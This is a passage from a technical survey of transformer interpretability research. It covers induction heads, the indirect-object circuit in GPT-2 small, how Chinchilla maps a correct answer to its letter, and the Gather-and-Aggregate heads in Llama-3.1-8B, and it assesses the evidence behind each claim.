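Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a second layer can greatly reduce the size a model needs. In their version of the task, the model must output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if there was none. Suppose a one-layer transformer has h heads, represents each position with m numbers, and uses p bits of precision. If it solves the task for sequences of n tokens drawn from three symbols, then

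hmp = Ω(n)

The product hmp must therefore grow at least in proportion to the sequence length n. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and a fixed m are enough, and p needs to grow only with the logarithm of n, if the vocabulary has at most n symbols. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the two-layer result to matching on any fixed number of preceding tokens, as the list would require.

The proof uses the transformer to send a message. Alice has k bits and Bob wants one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. She must send at least k bits, because with fewer, two different strings would produce the same message. Now place Alice's bits at the even positions of a sequence. Bob fills the odd positions with 0s, except for a question mark just before the bit he wants, and adds another question mark at the end. If the bits are 0, 1, 1, 0 and Bob wants the third, the sequence is

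0 0 0 1 ? 1 0 0 ?

The induction task at the last position asks what followed the previous question mark, and the answer, 1, is Bob's bit.

In a single layer, the last position's attention score for one of Alice's bits depends only on that bit and its position, not on the question mark next to it. Alice can therefore compute her share of the softmax average without knowing Bob's choice. For each head, she sends the weighted average of her values (m numbers) and the logarithm of their total weight. Bob adds his own share and computes the answer. The message is a constant times hmp bits long and must have at least k = (n − 1)/2 bits, which gives the bound.

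The theorem covers any encoding of position, any way of computing queries, keys and values from single tokens, and any processing of each position after attention, so a larger MLP wouldn't help. It doesn't cover the smeared-key models, because their keys depend on two tokens.

The bound applies to models that answer correctly on every possible sequence, and it rules out little at ordinary prompt lengths. A single layer with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads, 4,096 numbers per position and 16 bits of precision, so hmp is about 2.1 million, and the theorem would rule out success only on prompts of millions of tokens. The theorem also doesn't explain how a trained model with 32 layers retrieves information. Combining neighbouring tokens before the lookup is far more efficient, but this could be done by one previous-token head or divided among many heads.

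### How GPT-2 small chooses between two names

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

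A head that copied any earlier name would be as likely to produce John as Mary, so the model has to rule out John. Wang and colleagues describe four steps. They number layers and heads from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

1. At "went", previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 write that the preceding token was "John".
2. At the second "John", induction heads match on this mark and attend to "went", while duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Both groups write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
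3. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy this signal.
4. Also at "to", the signal changes the queries of the name mover heads. They attend less to John and more to Mary, and copy "Mary" to the output.

Step 2 relies on key composition, step 3 on value composition, and step 4 on query composition. The induction heads' role is unusual here because the model uses their output to locate the first "John" rather than to predict the next word.

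Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, using activations from a second prompt that replaced the names with three unrelated ones. They patched the direct path from each head to the logits and found that 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 were the main heads supporting the right name. These heads are called name movers, and their attention to "Mary" averaged 59%.

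The next experiment patched only what the name movers' queries read from each earlier head. The logit difference dropped significantly when the patched head was 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 or 8.10. Patching all four together moved the name movers' attention from Mary towards the first "John", the wrong name. Because the patch changed only the name movers' queries, this shift is direct evidence that the four heads and the name movers work in sequence.

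To find out what information the S-inhibition heads pass on, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Some alterations changed the repeated name, and others changed which of the two name positions it first occupied.

| What the S-inhibition heads signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Right name, right position | 3.55 |
| Random name, right position | 2.45 |
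| Right name, wrong position | −0.99 |
| Wrong name, wrong position | −3.16 |

The position in the signal matters more than the name. When the position is wrong, the model ranks "John" as the more likely name even if the signal contains the right name. Adding text before the sentence had almost no effect, which suggests that the signal encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John".

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads (18%), including some that lower the correct name's logit and backup heads that take over when the name movers are removed. Wang and colleagues give its size as 1.1% because they count each head separately at every token position.

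The account also predicts that if the model rules out repeated names, repeating Mary should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle made the model prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra text alone didn't cause the errors.

The explanation still has gaps. If the circuit were complete, removing some of its heads would affect the circuit and the full model equally. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal had unequal effects and found differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. They also kept the MLPs intact. Removing all the MLPs after the first layer left the model unable to do the task, so the attention heads aren't sufficient on their own.

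Munigety reran part of the analysis in 2026, using restoring patches on single heads at the final position. The three heads with the most positive effect were L9H9, L9H6 and L10H0, the same name movers in a different notation. L9H9, the head mentioned earlier that restored the entire effect by itself, still restored 96% when the prompts used different wording. This replicates the findings on the later heads in the circuit well, but it is less informative about their connection to the S-inhibition heads. The paired prompts differed only in their names, so both carried the same position signal, which is the larger part of what the S-inhibition heads pass on.

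The same later heads can also work with different earlier ones. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) used path patching on the larger GPT-2 medium. On the name task, inhibition heads again influenced the queries of the heads that copy the answer. On a task that asks for an object's colour, head 15.14 was again one of the copying heads, but a different class of earlier heads influenced their queries.

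### Induction heads in larger models

Much larger models also have induction heads, but how much these heads matter depends on the task. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head encodes which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. In the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", for example, such a head could encode that the task is to give the opposite. To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over normal prompts for a task and inserted the average into prompts with shuffled answers. A head scored highly if this made the right answer more likely.

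The top 2% of heads on each measure did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. However, heads in one group usually ranked near the 90th to 95th percentile on the other measure. Ablating the best induction heads could therefore also remove heads that encode the task. To avoid this, Yin and Steinhardt ablated each group while sparing the top 2% of the other.

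With this precaution, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced it much more. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more for a version of Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, although the gap shrank as models grew. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads during training, but no function-vector heads became induction heads.

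These findings seriously weaken the view that induction heads explain how large models learn tasks from examples. They are less relevant to retrieval, because Yin and Steinhardt describe the target output as absent from the prompt, so there is often nothing to copy. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split between the two measures in three further models. In those models, the damage from removing induction heads grew with a token's position in the text, while the damage from removing function-vector heads largely levelled off.

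Serial recall, repeating items in their original order, is close to retrieval. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models 500 words in random order, repeated a word from the middle, and measured the probability of the word that had followed it. They ablated heads in order of induction score. As the number of ablated heads rose from one to 100, this probability fell from 0.42% to 0.02% in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, from 4.3% to 1.4% in Mistral-7B, and from 0.35% to 0.16% in Gemma-2-9B. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near 0.06% throughout, so it showed little serial recall to begin with. Ablating 100 random heads usually raised the probability.

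The contrast with random heads makes general damage an unlikely explanation, but a hundred heads is about a tenth of those in Mistral. Most heads in these models had similar induction scores, so the ranking doesn't isolate a distinct group the way it does in small models. Removing heads from only the upper or lower half of the layers had less effect than removing the same number throughout the model. Serial recall in these models seems to depend on many heads spread across the layers.

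*Beyond Semantics* (2026), a second study from the same group, includes a test that resembles the list. Each prompt contained five three-token episodes, each with a unique cue, a shared middle token and a unique target. The prompt ended with one cue and the shared token, much as "scallops:" combines a unique word with a colon that appears on every line. Intact transformers usually gave the right target the highest probability. Ablating high-scoring induction heads often spread the probability across the targets of other episodes, as one would expect if the models could no longer use the cue to tell the episodes apart. Removing 50 or 100 random heads also sometimes disrupted the predictions.

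Smaller models can depend almost entirely on induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all the induction heads from three models trained on ordinary language and tested them on synthetic sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the one with 3 billion performed much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. MLPs also contribute to copying. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that removing the top induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, while removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16.

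All these ablations target the later head, whereas *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight or nine previous-token heads from three models with about a billion parameters or more and tested them on synthetic induction. Accuracy fell from 4.05% to 0% in Pythia 1B, from 1% to 0% in OLMo 1B, and from 4.8% to 0.3% in OLMoE. Removing matched random heads left Pythia at 4.4% and OLMo at 2.2% but lowered OLMoE to 1.3%. The Pythia result is the clearest evidence that induction still depends on previous-token heads at this size, although the intact model's accuracy was only about 4%.

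## Answer letters in Chinchilla 70B

In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, to find out whether methods that work on small models would still work on a much larger one. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads in 80 layers, while GPT-2 small has 144 heads in total. They tested the methods on multiple-choice questions that the model had to answer with the right letter. In the circuit they describe, earlier heads process the text of the right answer, and later heads use the result to select the matching letter.

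### Knowing an answer and naming its letter

One of the prompts used by Lieberum and colleagues is a multiple-choice question about when, according to Marx, religion would disappear. It lists four options labelled (A) to (D) and ends with "Answer: (". The correct option, about a socialist revolution, is C. They studied only how the model gets from the correct option to its letter, a step often called symbol binding.

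Three sizes of Chinchilla were scored on MMLU both by the probability they gave each answer letter and by the probability they gave each option's text. Random guessing would get 25% of the questions right.

| Model | Scored by letter | Scored by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

The 7B model does somewhat better than chance when scored on the text of the answers but not when scored on the letters, so it has some knowledge that it can't express as a letter. To check this, Lieberum and colleagues wrote questions that need no knowledge, such as which of four options corresponds to "concent", where one option is "concent" itself. Only the 70B model beat chance. The smaller models divided their probability evenly among the four letters, so they identified the answer format but not the correct letter.

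Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the skill appears late because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data, and later results fit this. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model can bind symbols. They also tested Olmo 7B at different points in its training, using questions that state the answer outright ("Corn is yellow. What color is corn?"). Accuracy rose from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps.

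### Finding the components that write the letter

Lieberum and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, they could calculate how much each one contributes directly to the logits:

contribution of f = W_U f(p) / RMS

Here f(p) is the component's output at the final position on prompt p, W_U is the matrix that converts the final vector into logits, and RMS is the size of that vector, which the model divides by before the conversion. They then subtracted the component's average contribution to the four letters. If a head adds 2 to the logit for C and 0.4 to each of the others, the average is 0.8 and its net contribution to C is 1.2. A component that raises all four logits equally scores zero, so this method deliberately ignores whatever makes the model answer with a letter at all.

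Lieberum and colleagues averaged the results over 128 prompts from six MMLU topics on which Chinchilla does well. 45 components, made up of 32 heads and 13 MLP layers, accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution. To test these components together, they took two prompts with different correct letters and copied the outputs of all 45 from the run on the first prompt into the run on the second. This recovered most of the model's performance on the first prompt, measured by loss and accuracy.

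The 45 components are therefore nearly sufficient to write the letter. But their copied outputs already contain whatever earlier components supplied, as in the "Nobel Peace" example, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the model found the letter.

Patching the components one at a time gave more confusing results. The two with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. When the right answer was B, almost all 45 had a negative total effect, so copying their outputs made B less likely relative to the other letters. Lieberum and colleagues couldn't explain this, but suspected that backup components distort the effect of patching a single one. There is much better evidence for the group as a whole than for any ranking within it.

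The 32 heads fall into four groups according to where they attend, though the boundaries are blurred. The groups are based on attention weights multiplied by the length of the value vector at each position, since a head can attend strongly to a position and copy almost nothing from it. Correct letter heads attend to the letter of the right option. Single letter heads mostly attend to one fixed letter, and uniform heads spread their attention over all four. Amplification heads attend to the last few tokens of the prompt and may strengthen information already there. The MLPs are also specialised, and most help with only one or two letters. Some of Chinchilla's general ability to answer multiple-choice questions may therefore come from combining parts that can't do the task in general.

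The head with the largest direct effect, L40H62 (head 62 in layer 40), is a correct letter head. Most of the remaining analysis is about how such heads find the right letter.

### From the answer's text to its letter

Each option's letter comes before its text, and the causal mask prevents a position from attending to later ones. If option C is "a socialist revolution", the model can't use that text to mark the letter "C" as belonging to the right answer.

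The mask allows information to flow from the letter to the text. An earlier head could copy "C" onto the words of the option, and a later head could attend to the right words and copy the letter from them, much as an induction head does. Lieberum and colleagues considered this possibility, but the heads that write the answer mostly attend to the letters themselves. Of the heads with high direct effects, only L24H18 and L28H23 drew much information from positions other than the letters, the opening words and the last few tokens. The correct letter heads must therefore use some other mechanism to select the letter they attend to.

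Lieberum and colleagues used path patching to find which earlier components influence the queries of the correct letter heads. They took each component's output at the final position from a prompt with a different right letter, and substituted it only in the input to a correct letter head at that position. They then measured whether the head's attention moved to the other prompt's right letter. Six heads had the strongest effects, and L24H18's was the largest and most consistent.

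Three of the six heads, L19H51, L24H18 and L26H20, attend from the final position to the last tokens of the correct option's text. Lieberum and colleagues named them content gatherers. These heads sometimes split their attention between the ends of two options, which may reflect uncertainty about the answer. The other three attend mostly to the last two tokens of the prompt and may clean up or amplify what the content gatherers write.

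On the Marx question, the proposed mechanism works as follows:

1. At the final "(", L24H18 attends to the end of the option about a socialist revolution and copies information about that option.
2. This information changes L40H62's query, also at the final "(".
3. L40H62 attends to the letter C and copies it, which raises C's logit.

The two heads are linked by query composition, like the S-inhibition heads and name movers in GPT-2 small.

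Path patching is good evidence for the second step, but Lieberum and colleagues measured the effect on attention, not on the answer. The total effect of L24H18, the layer-24 head mentioned earlier, far exceeds its direct effect. From this and the path patching, they concluded that L24H18 works mainly through the correct letter heads. The inference is reasonable, but they didn't cut only these connections and measure how much of the total effect disappeared. L24H18 might also pass information to other heads that write the answer.

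The evidence on what L40H62 copies is less direct. Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much each component's output at a letter would raise that letter's logit if a correct letter head attended there. Many MLP layers, mostly after layer 15, contribute whether or not the letter is the right one. They appear to strengthen the information about which letter the token is. The MLPs involved differ between correct letter heads, so the heads don't all read this information from the same directions in the residual stream.

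Lieberum and colleagues mark some connections in their circuit diagram as hypothesised but unproven. They believe amplification heads further strengthen the letter after the correct letter heads have written it, but they don't test this. They also leave open how an option's meaning collects in its last token, how the content gatherers find the right option, and whether the MLPs that build the values at the letters also build the keys. They speculate that a content gatherer's query contains a compressed version of the question, which the head compares with a summary of each option. Bick and colleagues later reinterpreted these heads as part of Gather-and-Aggregate, which includes an earlier head that writes such summaries.

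### What the correct letter heads match on

To find out what information the queries and keys contain, Lieberum and colleagues collected them from 1,024 prompts and split each into an average and a deviation from it:

q · k = q̄ · k̄ + Δq · k̄ + q̄ · Δk + Δq · Δk

The first two terms are the same for all four letters, so they can't favour one over another. The third would matter if the keys alone showed which answer is right. This is possible for later letters, since the position of "D" can attend to options A to C. A head could avoid attending to any letter that comes after the right answer and otherwise attend most to the letter with the most wrong answers before it. If C is right, this rule excludes D and ranks C above B and A. Lieberum and colleagues think another head, L30H45, may do something similar. In the correct letter heads, only the last term contained significant information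 about the right letter, so these heads need a query that varies with the answer.

Each head has 128 dimensions, but three captured about 65% to 80% of the variance in queries and keys. When Lieberum and colleagues calculated attention from these three dimensions alone and patched it into the model, it worked as well as attention calculated from the full vectors.

In this space, the keys form four clusters, one for each letter, at the corners of a tetrahedron. Three dimensions are expected, because four points always fit into three dimensions once their average is subtracted. It is more informative that the heads perform just as well when everything outside these dimensions is removed from the queries and keys.

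A simplified example shows how the matching works. Put the four keys at these corners:

A = (1, 1, 1), B = (1, −1, −1), C = (−1, 1, −1), D = (−1, −1, 1)

If the query is also (−1, 1, −1), its dot product with C is 3, and its dot product with each of the others is −1. If we use these as the scaled scores, C gets about 95% of the attention. If the query and the keys are all halved in length, the scores shrink to 0.75 and −0.25, and C gets only about 48%, although no vector has changed direction.

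In ordinary questions, C is both the third item in the list and the item labelled "C", so a head could match on either position or label. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three dimensions encode "Nth item in a list" and tested this by changing the prompts. Changing the separators between the options or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. But when the labels were random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss.

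The queries and keys for random letters pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were closer to the average. The heads therefore seem to use a general feature for an item's place in the list and something specific to the labels A to D. The general feature is unlikely to be a token's absolute position, because the patched prompts had different lengths.

With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task poorly even without intervention, and the correct letter heads didn't seem to contribute. Lieberum and colleagues noticed informally that the values at the numbers looked intact but received almost no attention, which suggests that the matching failed rather than the copying. They also had to reword the prompt for this test, so the numbers weren't the only change.

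In a forum post announcing the paper, co-author Nanda called the work a "many month manual slog" and guessed that features are this messy in models of every size. Labels also affect attention in Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model that takes images as well as text. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) identified four heads in this model that focused sharply on one option's label with every set of labels it tried, though the degree of focus varied between sets.

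### The same two steps in smaller models

Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for similar stages in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Olmo 7B Instruct. They moved the right answer to a different letter, then copied the residual stream at the final position from one version of the prompt into the other, one layer at a time. In Olmo, copying the residual stream after layer 24 switched the model's answer. Patching individual heads showed that a single head in that layer was responsible.

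Later layers turned this choice into a high logit for the letter. The attention heads in layers 26, 27 and 29 increased the right letter's lead over the others, while the MLPs mostly raised the logits of all four letters together. Only one to four of the 32 heads in each layer noticeably affected the letters' logits. This part of the evidence comes from converting the heads' outputs into logits, not from an intervention.

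Unusual labels separated the two stages. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first favoured letters from A to D in its intermediate layers, although they weren't in the prompt, and switched to the right label only at layer 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues also patched between prompts labelled A to D and prompts labelled 1 to 4, keeping the right option in the same place, and layer 29 again had the largest effect. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the right option and layer 29 its label.

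This resembles the division of labour in Chinchilla, where one group of heads identifies the option and another finds its letter. But Wiegreffe and colleagues patched layers and heads, not the connections between them, so their results show the order of events without showing that the heads in layer 29 use the output of the head in layer 24.

### Heads that select an option at the line break

In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) used a different method. For each head, they scored each option by the dot product of the query at the final position and the key at the line break after that option, and treated the highest-scoring option as the head's answer. They left out the step that adjusts queries and keys for position, so the highest-scoring option doesn't always receive the most attention.

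Heads that do well on this measure are called select-and-copy heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the reliable ones are in layers 12 to 21. With no examples in the prompt, the model itself scored 38.8% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation of a text, while its best head scored 63.4%. Each prompt had six options, two of which were always wrong.

When Tulchinskii and colleagues corrected the model's output for its general preference for certain letters, the model's score rose to 63.0%, so the head's advantage is smaller than it first appears. With five examples in the prompt, the uncorrected model scored 63.6% and the best head 64.9%. In many cases the model had apparently selected the right option but failed to produce its letter, which is more evidence that selecting an option and naming its letter are separate steps.

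Zero-ablating all the select-and-copy heads reduced Llama-3.1-8B to near-random accuracy. It also did substantial damage to the instruction-tuned version and a distilled DeepSeek model, but in some cases removing the same number of random heads did at least as much. The ablation is therefore convincing only for the base model. Many heads also carry the same information. On questions that only ask for a matching word, each of the top 20 heads in Llama-3.1-8B scored at least 99.5%, so a high score is poor evidence that the model needs that head.

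These heads are not the same as Chinchilla's correct letter heads. The line break comes after an option's letter and text, so the attention mask allows information from both to collect there, and one later head could select the option and copy its letter. Without examples in the prompt, the keys at the letters themselves were almost useless for this score in Llama-3.1-8B. With five examples, they worked well for some heads, and Tulchinskii and colleagues suggest there are several types of select-and-copy head. They didn't test which earlier component, if any, brings the letter to the line break.

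### Where the model marks the right option

Lieberum and colleagues left open how the content gatherers find the right text. Features that Kamath and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest one way. On the question about the end of the Second World War, where the right option was B, a fairly small group of heads attended to that option because its keys contained "correct answer" features. These heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and do so more strongly when the prompt calls for a multiple-choice answer.

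They then suppressed these features on option B and added them to A or C, which changed Haiku's answer. This is causal evidence that the mark influences the choice. The experiment doesn't show exactly where the mark has to be, because they changed every token from the start of one option's text to the start of the next option's text, including that option's letter.

In Haiku, the keys indicate which answer is right, but in Chinchilla's correct letter heads they don't. The findings are compatible because they concern different positions. A mark on or after an option's text can guide a head that reads the text, such as a content gatherer. A head that reads the letter before the text still needs a query that specifies which letter to choose.

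But such a mark can't be the whole explanation. *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the model can't judge some options when it first reads them. If the question is which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, the model can't mark the first option until it has read the second. If the question comes after the list, the model can't mark any option until it has read the question.

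The post tested this second case on three Llama 3 models, using for each a type of question on which the model scored above 90% in either order. The heads that contributed 80% of the direct effect were nearly the same in both orders, and the highest-ranked heads were identical. The heads that write the answer can therefore work without a mark on the options.

The models may still find the right option in different ways in the two cases. The ranking used direct effects, so it could miss earlier heads that work mainly through later ones, as L24H18 does. The same later heads could receive their information from a mark on the options in one order and from other components in the other order. In GPT-2 medium, similar copying heads work with different earlier heads on different tasks. Path patching on both kinds of prompt could settle the question, but the post didn't use it.

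In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence for marks on the options in ordinary prompts. They studied questions that Llama 3 answers correctly by default but incorrectly when a persuasive passage precedes the options. The head that mattered most was L17H24, which has the same layer and head number as one of the best select-and-copy heads in Llama-3.1-8B. A single direction in the options' representations largely controls which option the head attends to, and changing the representations along that direction steers the answer.

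The head's outputs form four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, the same shape as the keys in Chinchilla. The similarity may mean little, since any four distinct and roughly equally spaced choices would produce it. The tokens of each option already carry a code for that option before the head reads them, and the head copies this code almost unchanged. Sun and colleagues distinguish L17H24 from correct letter heads, which attend to the labels. L17H24 selects an option and passes on its identity in one step, whereas in Chinchilla a content gatherer does the first job and a correct letter head does the second. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) report heads that attend to the letter a user has suggested.

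## The Gather and Aggregate heads of Llama-3.1-8B

In 2025, Bick and colleagues proposed a mechanism for in-context retrieval called Gather-and-Aggregate. In their account of Llama-3.1-8B, the Gather Head, L16H22, condenses each answer option into the line break that ends it. At the end of the prompt, the Aggregate Head, L17H24, then attends to these line breaks and copies from the correct one.

In the question about 802.11 wireless operations, the options are "A. WPA", "B. Access Point", "C. WAP" and "D. Access Port", each on its own line, and the prompt ends with "Answer:". The proposed mechanism has three steps:

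1. At the line break after each option, L16H22 attends to that option's tokens and copies information about them. The second line break then holds information about both the letter B and the words "Access Point".
2. At the final position, L17H24 attends to the four line breaks and gives the second one far more weight than the others.
3. L17H24 copies what the second line break holds, which raises the logit of B.

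In practice, both heads also spend some attention on irrelevant tokens, including attention sinks, which attract attention regardless of their content.

The strongest evidence for this account comes from a version of Llama-3.1-8B with almost half its layers removed, where removing either head reduces MMLU accuracy to chance. Removing a single head from the complete model does much less damage.

### Pruning the model

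Bick and colleagues examined layers before heads. They compared MMLU with six other benchmarks: ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy, PIQA, Winogrande, OpenBookQA and HellaSwag. The six test factual knowledge and common sense but require little retrieval from the prompt, so a component that matters only for MMLU is probably involved in retrieval.

They removed layers one at a time, starting from the last, and measured the scores after each removal. A shortened model can still answer because every layer adds to the same residual stream, which can be converted into logits after any layer. The average score on the six benchmarks fell gradually, while MMLU accuracy stayed fairly stable until the loss of one particular layer made it drop sharply. The shortest version that still did well ends at layer 17, counting from zero. It has 18 of the original 32 layers and about 4 billion parameters, and it scored 66%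 on MMLU.

Next, they removed one layer at a time from this short model, restoring each before removing another. Removing layer 16 or layer 17 greatly reduced MMLU accuracy but only slightly affected the other scores. The result for layer 17 is partly due to the method, since they had stopped pruning just before MMLU accuracy collapsed, but the method did not guarantee that layer 16 would matter too. They also separately pruned only the attention heads of the last layers and kept the MLPs. The scores changed in a similar way, which suggests that the heads contribute more to this ability than the MLPs do.

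Finally, they set the output of each head in layers 16 and 17 to zero, one head at a time. Very few of these heads affected the MMLU score, and those that did had almost no effect on the other benchmarks. They kept two heads, L16H22 and L17H24, for the main test.

Bick and colleagues also conclude from the pruning that MMLU depends more on retrieval than on stored knowledge. Judged by the other six benchmarks, the short model has very little stored knowledge. It averages 39% on them, compared with 68.5% for the complete model. Guessing would average about 33%, because two of the six give two choices per question and the others usually give four.

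But retrieval can't supply the fact that the central node of a wireless network is an access point, so a model that scores 66% on MMLU must still store a lot of knowledge. The short model more likely scores low on the six benchmarks because it has become bad at predicting ordinary text, since those benchmarks compare the likelihoods of full answers. If so, it has the opposite problem to the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which could express some of its knowledge as text but not as a letter. Running the six benchmarks on the short model as lettered questions would test this.

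### Removing the heads separately and together

To test the pair, Bick and colleagues switched off the other 31 heads in layer 16 and the other 31 in layer 17. They left all 512 heads in layers 0 to 15 on. Then they measured accuracy with both heads in the pair on, with each one on alone, and with neither.

| Heads left in layers 16 and 17 | MMLU | Average of the other six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
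| L16H22 and L17H24 | 66.32% | 39.09% |
| L17H24 only | 24.36% | 39.18% |
| L16H22 only | 25.59% | 39.21% |
| Neither | 25.56% | 39.21% |

The short model scores nearly as well as the complete model (68.1%) when it has both heads, but no better than guessing when it has only one. Scores on the other benchmarks barely change, which is some evidence against general damage to the model, although their average was already close to chance and had little room to fall.

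These results rule out the two heads performing independent lookups. If L17H24 could find and copy the right letter without L16H22, the model would beat chance with L17H24 alone, and the same applies to L16H22. The results also rule out the two heads being backups for each other, because then either one would be enough.

They are weaker evidence that one head feeds the other. Accuracy drops by 41.96 points without L16H22, 40.73 without L17H24, and 40.76 without both, so the interaction is 41.93 points. Heads in series would produce this pattern, but so would any two components that the short model can't do without, since removing either head already lowers accuracy to chance. The small differences between the three low scores mean little, since a model that always gave the same letter would also score about 25%.

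The short model's structure provides a better argument. When both heads are present, L17H24 is the only component after layer 16 that moves information between positions, so what L16H22 writes at a line break can affect the answer only if L17H24 reads it.

Alternatively, L16H22 may act at the final position. Its output there could change L17H24's query, as a content gatherer's does in Chinchilla, or combine with L17H24's output in the last MLP. The four scores show that anything L16H22 writes at the final position is useless without L17H24, but not which of these routes the model uses.

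### Restricting where the heads can attend

In a second experiment, Bick and colleagues kept the pruned model and restricted the route information could take by masking the attention patterns of the remaining heads in its last two layers. The Gather Head could attend only within each option, including its line break, and the Aggregate Head could attend only to the line breaks. The mask didn't fix the weights among the permitted positions, so L17H24 still had to give more weight to the correct line break.

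The paper reports that the masked model matched the unmodified model's MMLU accuracy, but gives no figures. The match is probably approximate, since the pruned model was already almost two points below the unmodified one before masking.

If the accuracy held up as reported, this is the best evidence that the information passes through the line breaks. Under the mask, L16H22 can't carry the options to the final position, so it can help only by changing what L17H24 reads at the line breaks. L17H24 can't read the letters A to D where they first appear, so the letter it writes must come from a line break.

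A mask can also strengthen a head's signal. Suppose L17H24 normally gives 60% of its attention to an attention sink, 30% to the second line break and 10% to the other three. If the mask acts before the softmax, as the causal mask does, the sink's share moves to the permitted positions. The second line break then gets 30/40, or 75%, and the other three get 25% in total. The masked head may therefore copy the answer more strongly than the original. Equal accuracy would show that the proposed pattern is enough for the task, but not that the head contributes equally in both cases.

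Bick and colleagues didn't restrict the 512 heads in the earlier layers, some of which may also write to the line breaks or mark the right option before L16H22 reads it. Their claim that a single head is sufficient for more than 66% accuracy refers to a single head in the last layer, which depends on all the layers below it. The pair is sufficient for the last stage of the task.

The experiment also does not show what L16H22 contributes. It may supply the letter (value composition), the information that makes the correct line break match L17H24's query (key composition), or both. One could test this by removing L16H22 and checking whether L17H24 still attends more to the correct line break than to the others.

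Path patching the keys and values separately would be a more direct test. Bick and colleagues mention activation patching as an alternative for models whose two heads are several layers apart, because pruning detects such pairs less reliably. Activation patching would be equally useful for heads in adjacent layers, where pruning can find the pair but can't separate keys from values.

### Which head finds the answer

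Bick and colleagues summarise the mechanism: "one head gathers the location of the target, and another aggregates the content." In their summary for general readers, they similarly write that one part identifies the relevant information and another integrates it into the response. Both versions suggest that the earlier head finds the answer.

In their detailed description, the Gather Head instead condenses every option, right or wrong, and the Aggregate Head chooses among the results. This version is more plausible because, in the key-value task, the question about "scallops" comes after the four-line list, so no head working at a line break can identify which line will matter. A Gather Head can only prepare every line for a later lookup.

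MMLU is less clear because the question comes before the options. Components in the first 16 layers could mark an option as correct while processing its text, as happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and L16H22 might then copy that mark into the line break along with the letter. Even so, each mark would be about a single option. The four options compete in L17H24's softmax, where more attention to one line break means less for the others.

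The later head's name can be misleading for a similar reason. "Aggregate" describes the calculation, a weighted sum over all the options. But when the head works well, it puts nearly all the weight on one option, so it in effect selects that option.

### Two meanings of "gather"

Bick and colleagues took the name "Gather Head" from Chinchilla's content gatherers and treat the two as the same kind of head. However, Gather Heads and content gatherers read and write in different places.

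| | Content gatherer in Chinchilla | Gather Head in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | The last tokens of the right option | The tokens of every option |
| Where it writes | The final position | The line break after each option |
| Whether it selects an option | Usually | No |
| What it changes in the later head | The query | The keys, the values or both |
| Where the later head attends | The letter before the right option | The line break after the right option |

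Bick and colleagues also credit Lieberum and colleagues with observing heads in Chinchilla that collect an option's tokens in its line break. But Lieberum and colleagues said that content gatherers attend from the final position, and they left open how an option's meaning reaches its last token. Bick and colleagues also say that the later "correct letter heads" are named for attending to the right option's summary token, whereas in Chinchilla these heads attend to the letter itself.

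A content gatherer more closely resembles Llama's Aggregate Head (L17H24) in position and function. Both attend from the final position to the end of one option, but L17H24 can copy the letter directly from the line break, whereas Chinchilla needs a separate head to find the letter.

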